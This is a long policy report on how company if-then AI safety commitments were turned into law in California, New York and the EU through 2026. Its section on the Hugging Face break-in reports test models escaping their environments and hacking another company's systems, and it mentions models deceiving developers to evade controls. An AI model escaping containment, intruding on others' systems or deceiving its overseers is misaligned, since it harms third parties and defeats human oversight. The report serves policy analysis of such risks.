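# From company if-then commitments to law: how far governments had adopted Karnofsky's framework by the end of 2026

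## What Karnofsky proposed in 2024 and what he changed in 2026

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, specific safeguards must be in place, and the developer must delay releasing the model or developing it further until they are. Holden Karnofsky made the case for such commitments in September 2024 in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He took the term from another paper. The idea dated from about 2023, when he worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. By the time he wrote the paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy of this kind, usually called a "safety framework", and sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to have one.

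Karnofsky meant the company promises as a first stage. Developers would try the commitments out, and governments would later turn the workable ones into regulation and probably into international agreements. This has partly happened, as California, New York and the European Union now require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). But in the same February 2026 announcement that noted these laws, Anthropic introduced a rewrite of its own framework, the first that any company had published, and dropped the promise to pause. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025, led the rewrite.

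### The example: a model that can coach a novice

Karnofsky's paper centers on one example of a tripwire capability, his term for an AI ability that triggers a commitment. The example is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In footnotes, he suggested that this person probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. He set no figure for "catastrophic", but offered the Covid-19 pandemic's 7–13 million excess deaths as one reference point.

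Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer also want to. The worry is that a model able to stand in for an expert adviser would supply that knowledge to anyone with access to it.

A developer whose model has the tripwire capability would need two safeguards. It would have to limit the model to settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It would also have to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, with which anyone can run a copy) so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. The first safeguard would do little without the second, because a thief who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. For the same reason, Karnofsky saw a case against publishing the weights of such a model, though he left that question open.

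If the developer cannot manage both safeguards, it should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire.

It is hard to tell when a model is near the tripwire. The ideal evaluation (a test of dangerous abilities) would give one group of novices basic equipment and the model, give a second group only the equipment, and compare how many succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser to a would-be attacker, but doing well doesn't show that it would be one. Karnofsky therefore proposed a buffer, in which developers would bring in the safeguards when evaluations suggest that the tripwire is close, without waiting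 for proof. This looked like a technicality in 2024, when even the best models seemed far from the tripwire.

### Voluntary first, then law

Karnofsky did not expect companies to keep voluntary promises in the long run if doing so meant passing up large commercial opportunities. He also expected any given capability to get cheaper to build, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them followed the same practices. He concluded that regulators should eventually hold developers to stricter rules than developers would choose for themselves.

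Karnofsky still wanted company commitments to come before law, because nobody yet knew how to write the law. The oldest company policy was a year old. There was no settled way to measure dangerous capabilities or to tell when a safeguard was good enough, and companies could work out how by trying. The if-then form also let people who disagreed about the future agree to the same commitments. Someone who thought AI would not reach a tripwire capability for years, or ever, was agreeing to little more than running some tests.

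Karnofsky offered an illustrative timetable, which he hedged heavily. Over the next one to two years, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments, and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would advise on where the tripwires should lie. Formal industry standards and outside audits would start to matter after that. Regulation could follow once the practices had matured, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", or around the autumn of 2026. He thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments before then, but they could give companies incentives to write their own and ask awkward questions at hearings.

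He also allowed that a company might reserve the right to stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models. This is a minor provision in the Carnegie Endowment paper, and Karnofsky hoped that such a situation was not imminent.

A company promise and a law can use the same if-then wording and still bind a developer very differently. They can differ in who sets the threshold, who sets the safeguards, whether the law requires a halt when the safeguards are missing, and who checks compliance. Under the company frameworks of 2024, the developer set the threshold and the safeguards, and no law required a halt. The developer mostly checked itself, with some stated intentions to bring in outside auditors.

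### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic harm until the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such sentence.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compared the two versions for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. It does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone. It also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is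 going ahead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which it grades itself on and says are not hard commitments.

The new policy changed less than one might think for the model that can coach a novice. Anthropic had switched on its safeguards against this kind of misuse in May 2025, chiefly filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers, along with tighter security. Under version 3.0, it commits to keep protections at least that strong for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, ahead of schedule. But the policy no longer sets a consequence for failing to meet its commitments. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it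 could not meet even the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

Checking remains mostly in-house. At first Anthropic required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered an extremely capable model and Anthropic had blacked out a significant part of it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to ask for an outside review.

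### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and he presented it as a correction of design mistakes. Among other things, he argued that if Anthropic alone stopped, developers who may be less careful would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence over how the technology turns out. He also did not think a lone pause would work as a warning, because the evidence was so unclear that he expected others to see it as a false alarm.

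Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Karnofsky's buffer worked in the sense that Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it did not produce the kind of finding that persuades other companies or governments to act.

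His other argument is about incentives inside the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant stopping work, perhaps for years. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the highest grade of security for model weights "currently not possible". The prospect of stopping gave everyone involved a reason to conclude that a model had not yet crossed the threshold. Karnofsky said he had felt that pressure himself, though he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

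This second argument seems the stronger of the two, and it is also the bigger problem for the original idea. The threat of a halt was supposed to make companies hurry with their safeguards. If it also makes them reluctant to interpret their own test results honestly, then a framework that relies on developers to test their own models has a basic flaw.

### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make later agreements harder to reach, both among developers and with governments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. At least one similar conversation is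 recorded in writing. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence that committed it to pausing.

Anthropic's defenders answer that the company could always revise the policy, and that its text said so. Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that they could not move. The policy also had an escape clause, which in the first version covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later widened it to allow the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act.

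The reply is correct about the text, but it does not fully answer the complaint. The old clause excused Anthropic once a reckless rival had reached the threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that under the new policy, Anthropic may reach the threshold first. Williams and Freund describe the same shift, saying that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might relax if others did not follow, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

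The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests about what Anthropic should have done in 2026. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. He objected that Anthropic had received years of goodwill for a commitment it was free to rewrite. This criticism applies less to Karnofsky than to his employer, because he had written in 2024 that voluntary promises would not be enough. Habryka also acknowledged that Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker commitment than his colleagues did.

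### What this does to the case for law

The voluntary stage was supposed to give regulators tested practices, and it partly did. Companies showed they could write frameworks, and Anthropic showed it could run misuse filters with tolerable drawbacks. But nobody tested the halt, since Anthropic never paused under the old policy and then gave up the promise to do so. Karnofsky has observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does. On that view, the February change leaves legislators with no working example of a halt to copy. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic when they loosen their own promises, without taking on its reporting duties.

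The same events strengthen the argument for common rules. If a company that set out to make safety its selling point says it cannot stop while its competitors continue, then only a rule that stops all of them could work. Williams and Freund infer that Anthropic, by its own logic, should have been pushing harder for regulation.

A law would bind a company's rivals too, but someone would still have to decide, from the same ambiguous tests, whether a model could coach a novice. A company facing a legal halt would have at least as much reason as one under a voluntary commitment to argue that its model could not. So it matters more who does the checking when the rule is binding.

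### A threshold met and a delay nobody required

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is roughly two years' worth of progress in one. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic plans to keep fuller records of critical development work, do more ambitious security research and assess its models' alignment more systematically. It also recommends tougher measures to the industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." On Karnofsky's account, crossing the equivalent line in the old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown. Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer meant stopping, which could support his point about incentives, but could equally show that meeting the threshold now requires little of the company.

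On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had slowed down after all. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest phase of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. His statement, reproduced on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), attributes the delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently decided to require of itself and does not attribute it to any incident. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of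 new advanced models.

This is how an if-then commitment is meant to work, with development waiting until the safeguards are ready. But Anthropic chose the standard, the timing and the length of the pause, and it can change any of them. One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic began admitting that autumn are better placed to find out because they have access like that of employees, but that access depends on Anthropic's invitation.

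The delay weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development.

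Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. The difference is one measure of the gap between what a company will do alone and what it would accept as a rule for everyone. He also wants any federal statute to set minimum requirements that states may exceed. States have done most of the American lawmaking so far.

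## California's two bills and the American laws that followed

California has tried two ways of writing an if-then commitment into law. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have forbidden developers to release a model that was too dangerous. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, lets each large developer write its own rules and penalizes it for breaking them. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills.

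### SB 1047: the ban in the statute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied only to very large models. As passed, it defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) also counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, starting by January 2027.

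These numbers only determined who had to follow the rules. The ban depended on the risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that described the developer's tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

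For the model that can coach a novice, the bill's requirements come close to what Karnofsky described. The developer would have had to test for the ability and guard against misuse and theft, including by well-resourced attackers. Releasing the model would have been illegal if its filters were too weak, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. Unlike Karnofsky's proposal, the bill would have let the developer keep such a model for further training and evaluation.

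From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing power, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

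The bill's weak point was the word "unreasonable". It set no test result at which a model became too dangerous to release. A developer with ambiguous biology results would have first decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state would have had to prove it wrong in court. A court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of similar companies when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. That comparison would have helped against a company that lagged behind the rest, but much less if they all loosened their protocols together.

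### Newsom's veto

Eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject the bill. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what the technology could do, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

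The complaint about use has some merit for AI in general but very little for the novice example, because a would-be attacker would look for coaching from an ordinary chatbot, which no one would label a high-risk setting. The complaint about size is reasonable, but it applies equally to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and which Newsom signed.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, whose report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener built on the report when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, called the expanded bill a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement. Newsom's signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

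### SB 53: the company's own rules, made binding

The law took effect in January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

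A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company:

- sets and tests thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies protections when a model reaches them, and reviews those protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outside assessors
- secures the weights of unreleased models
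- responds to incidents and manages the risks of its own internal use.

It must also cover internal governance, updates to the framework and the use of recognized standards. The company decides what to write under each of these headings, and the statute sets no minimum threshold or safeguard.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. For models it uses internally, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and the public has no right to see them.

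A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply to failing to report, publishing a noncompliant document, making a false statement about the framework or violating the framework.

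A company may rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version along with a justification. No official has to approve either one. These terms allow changes such as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. A company that sees it is about to miss one of its own requirements can change the requirement first, though the rewrite does not excuse an earlier breach.

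### What SB 53 requires for the novice example

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This is very close to Karnofsky's tripwire, but with a far lower number of victims. The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A developer could argue that its model only repeats textbooks, but this would be hard to argue if the model helps a novice correct mistakes step by step.

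The developer therefore has to explain how it would recognize and respond to this ability. It has to carry out the assessments it promised, publish summaries of them at release, and avoid misleading anyone about the results. If its framework rules out release without strong misuse filters, releasing the model without them is a violation.

But no clause in SB 53 forbids the release itself, so a company whose framework contains no such promise can release the model without violating the statute. A company that breaks its promise faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek court orders, but SB 53 allows them only to protect whistleblowers.

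### The break-in at Hugging Face

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of this triggered California's law. The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold.

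The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The same threshold applies to autonomous cyberattacks, which are on the list of catastrophic risks.

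An incident that hurts nobody can still qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Breaking into another company's systems does not by itself meet these conditions.

The models were also still in testing, so the duty to publish a risk summary at release did not yet apply. SB 53 does cover internal use, but through periodic summaries of risk assessments. Officials might have learned from such a summary that an escape was possible, but not that one had happened.

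Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. SB 1047 would probably have done better on reporting. Its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and it did not require an injury. The developer would have had 72 hours to report. But an incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would not have stopped the tests, because it exempted reasonable evaluation. The security measures and shutdown capability it required before training began were more relevant.

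### What California did next

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the novice example, in which the model gives dangerous advice without breaking into anything.

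Newsom responded with an executive order on 18 September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order directed state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators, independent verification of companies' frameworks, and a "kill switch", along with wider incident reporting. Newsom had vetoed some of these measures two years earlier. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the order did not itself require a kill switch.

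The recommendations, published on 18 November, would bring back much of SB 1047. According to the state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes the shutdown power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Unlike a ban on release, a shutdown order comes after the danger has appeared, which in the novice example could be after the attacker has already received the advice.

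The state could also cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. The campaign group AI Special Session wants lawmakers to pass such a cap now and objects that the report does not recommend doing so.

All of this was still a proposal in early December. Newsom had signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither lets the state block a model. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The break-in did not lead to a penalty under SB 53 because it fell outside the rules the state could have enforced.

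### Evidence first, or substance removed?

The best argument for SB 53 is that it is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, argues that policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check what they claim.

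Critics say lobbying stripped the law of its substance. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened it under pressure from the technology industry and dropped safety and liability provisions. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), found that late amendments had narrowed who could claim whistleblower protection.

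The text supports him on that point. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Under SB 53, an engineer on another team who comes across a danger has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

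Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Newsom had already vetoed a release ban, and his working group favored disclosure, so Wiener had little reason to expect a second ban to survive.

The summer of 2026 is stronger evidence against the defenders than this history is, because the law was designed to gather evidence and it missed the most important incident of its first year. The "verify" part is also weak, since SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a model or order an audit. Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this, writing that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but even those companies' critics would be unlikely to call these concessions industry-friendly.

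### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same model but has stricter reporting rules. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this provision, so the governors of both states have now rejected a ban of this kind. Illinois has since adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

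### Congress

Congress could override all of these state laws with a federal law, which is known as preemption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's approach, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

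As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law of either kind. The Great American AI Act was still a draft and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still a House bill, so neither gave the government power to stop a release or displaced any state law. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block a model. No state has that power, but the European Union has given it to its regulators. Other House plans would leave stronger state laws in place.

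## The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union regulates frontier models through a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, that describes one way to comply with the Act. Under the Code, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, a rule much like the one that the governors of California and New York rejected. However, the Code also lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

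### A binding law and a voluntary code

The Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

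The computing threshold is only a proxy, because the Act defines systemic risk by whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they warned in a statement released with the chapter that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its power to raise the threshold, or to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

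Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the if-then procedure. Meta refused to sign any of it.

Meta still has to obey the Act. A company may show that it complies by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In practice, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, still seems to judge companies against the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

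Fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would not automatically be fined. It would lose its easiest proof of compliance, and the Commission could argue that the company had failed to reduce systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

### The procedure, step by step

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* builds on the kind of document the leading developers already had. Each company writes a framework that defines tiers of risk and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The company also has to estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its existing models have reached. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of final approval.

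The company then identifies the risks from a particular model. The Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

For each of the four fixed risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. The Code specifies which risks a company must consider, but it sets no tiers itself and leaves the company to decide how much risk is too much.

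The rules on evaluation are more demanding. Testers must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless the company can show that the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

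The company compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it is foreseeable that they soon will be, the company must fix the problem before going further. That can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model. The company then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

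The Code lets a company revise its framework if it records what it changed and why, and sends the AI Office the new version. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right to argue that defining criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. The new version must still be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves. This would make it harder for companies to justify weakening their rules by pointing out that competitors had done the same.

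By the time it releases the model, the company must give the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report must include the relevant evaluation results, random samples of the model's answers, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office does not have to approve it. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days after the release, as long as it submits an interim version first.

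Companies must also report serious incidents within a set time after learning that their model was involved: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cyberattack can count even if nobody is hurt, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside California's SB 53, fits the Code's description of a serious incident.

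One provision bears on Karnofsky's worry that people inside a company will feel pressure to conclude that a model is safe. A company can meet the Code's rules on internal responsibility partly by having an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or products. This executive would still work for the company, but would have less to lose from a delay than the head of research. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of these rules, offers a checklist for dividing up the responsibilities.

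### A model that can coach a novice

The Code's description of chemical and biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That covers the novice example, so a company would have to assess this risk and define a tier for it. The company could use Karnofsky's suggestion of a 10 percent chance that the novice succeeds, or choose a much looser tier if it could justify the choice to the AI Office.

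If the model's biology results were as ambiguous as Anthropic's, a developer could have argued under SB 1047 that they did not amount to an unreasonable risk. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, so uncertainty should count against release. This margin is Karnofsky's buffer in legal language, although the company decides how wide it should be.

The safeguards would have to withstand users who try to trick the model or retrain it. The Code's examples include filtering questions and answers and not offering the weights for public download. The company must also protect the weights from insiders and from outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place. Such a group is reasonably close to the terrorist group in Karnofsky's proposal. The Code does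 not explicitly require protection against states.

The security rules exempt any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If another developer published a stronger model, a company could stop guarding its own, even if its own could coach a novice. The exemption makes some sense, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but one open release can remove the security duty for many companies.

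If the safeguards were not good enough, the company could not release the model and would have to pause development until they were. SB 1047 would have allowed further training, so on this point the Code is closer to what Karnofsky proposed.

Anthropic signed the Code and later dropped the promise to pause from its own policy, but in Europe it is still committed to not proceeding when it finds a risk unacceptable. The Code never defines "acceptable", so Anthropic or any other signatory could try to argue that a risk is acceptable because stopping would only let a less careful rival take the lead. It isn't clear whether the AI Office would accept that argument.

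### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed a different part of the Act, the rules on "high-risk" AI systems. This category is based on how people use AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay did not affect the rules for models, which cover the novice example.

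The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company just for refusing an information request.

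A company may therefore have to stop because of its own assessment or because the Commission restricts its model. But no company needs the Commission's permission to release a model, so a developer that wrongly judged its model to be safe would normally release it before the Commission restricted it.

The procedural rules followed on 10 August. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out how companies must give access to their models, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine is imposed.

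The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative, and says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

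Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or restricted any model under these powers by early December.

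That is only four months, and investigations take time, but researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission beforehand to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which joined the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission is also under pressure to hold back. When it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

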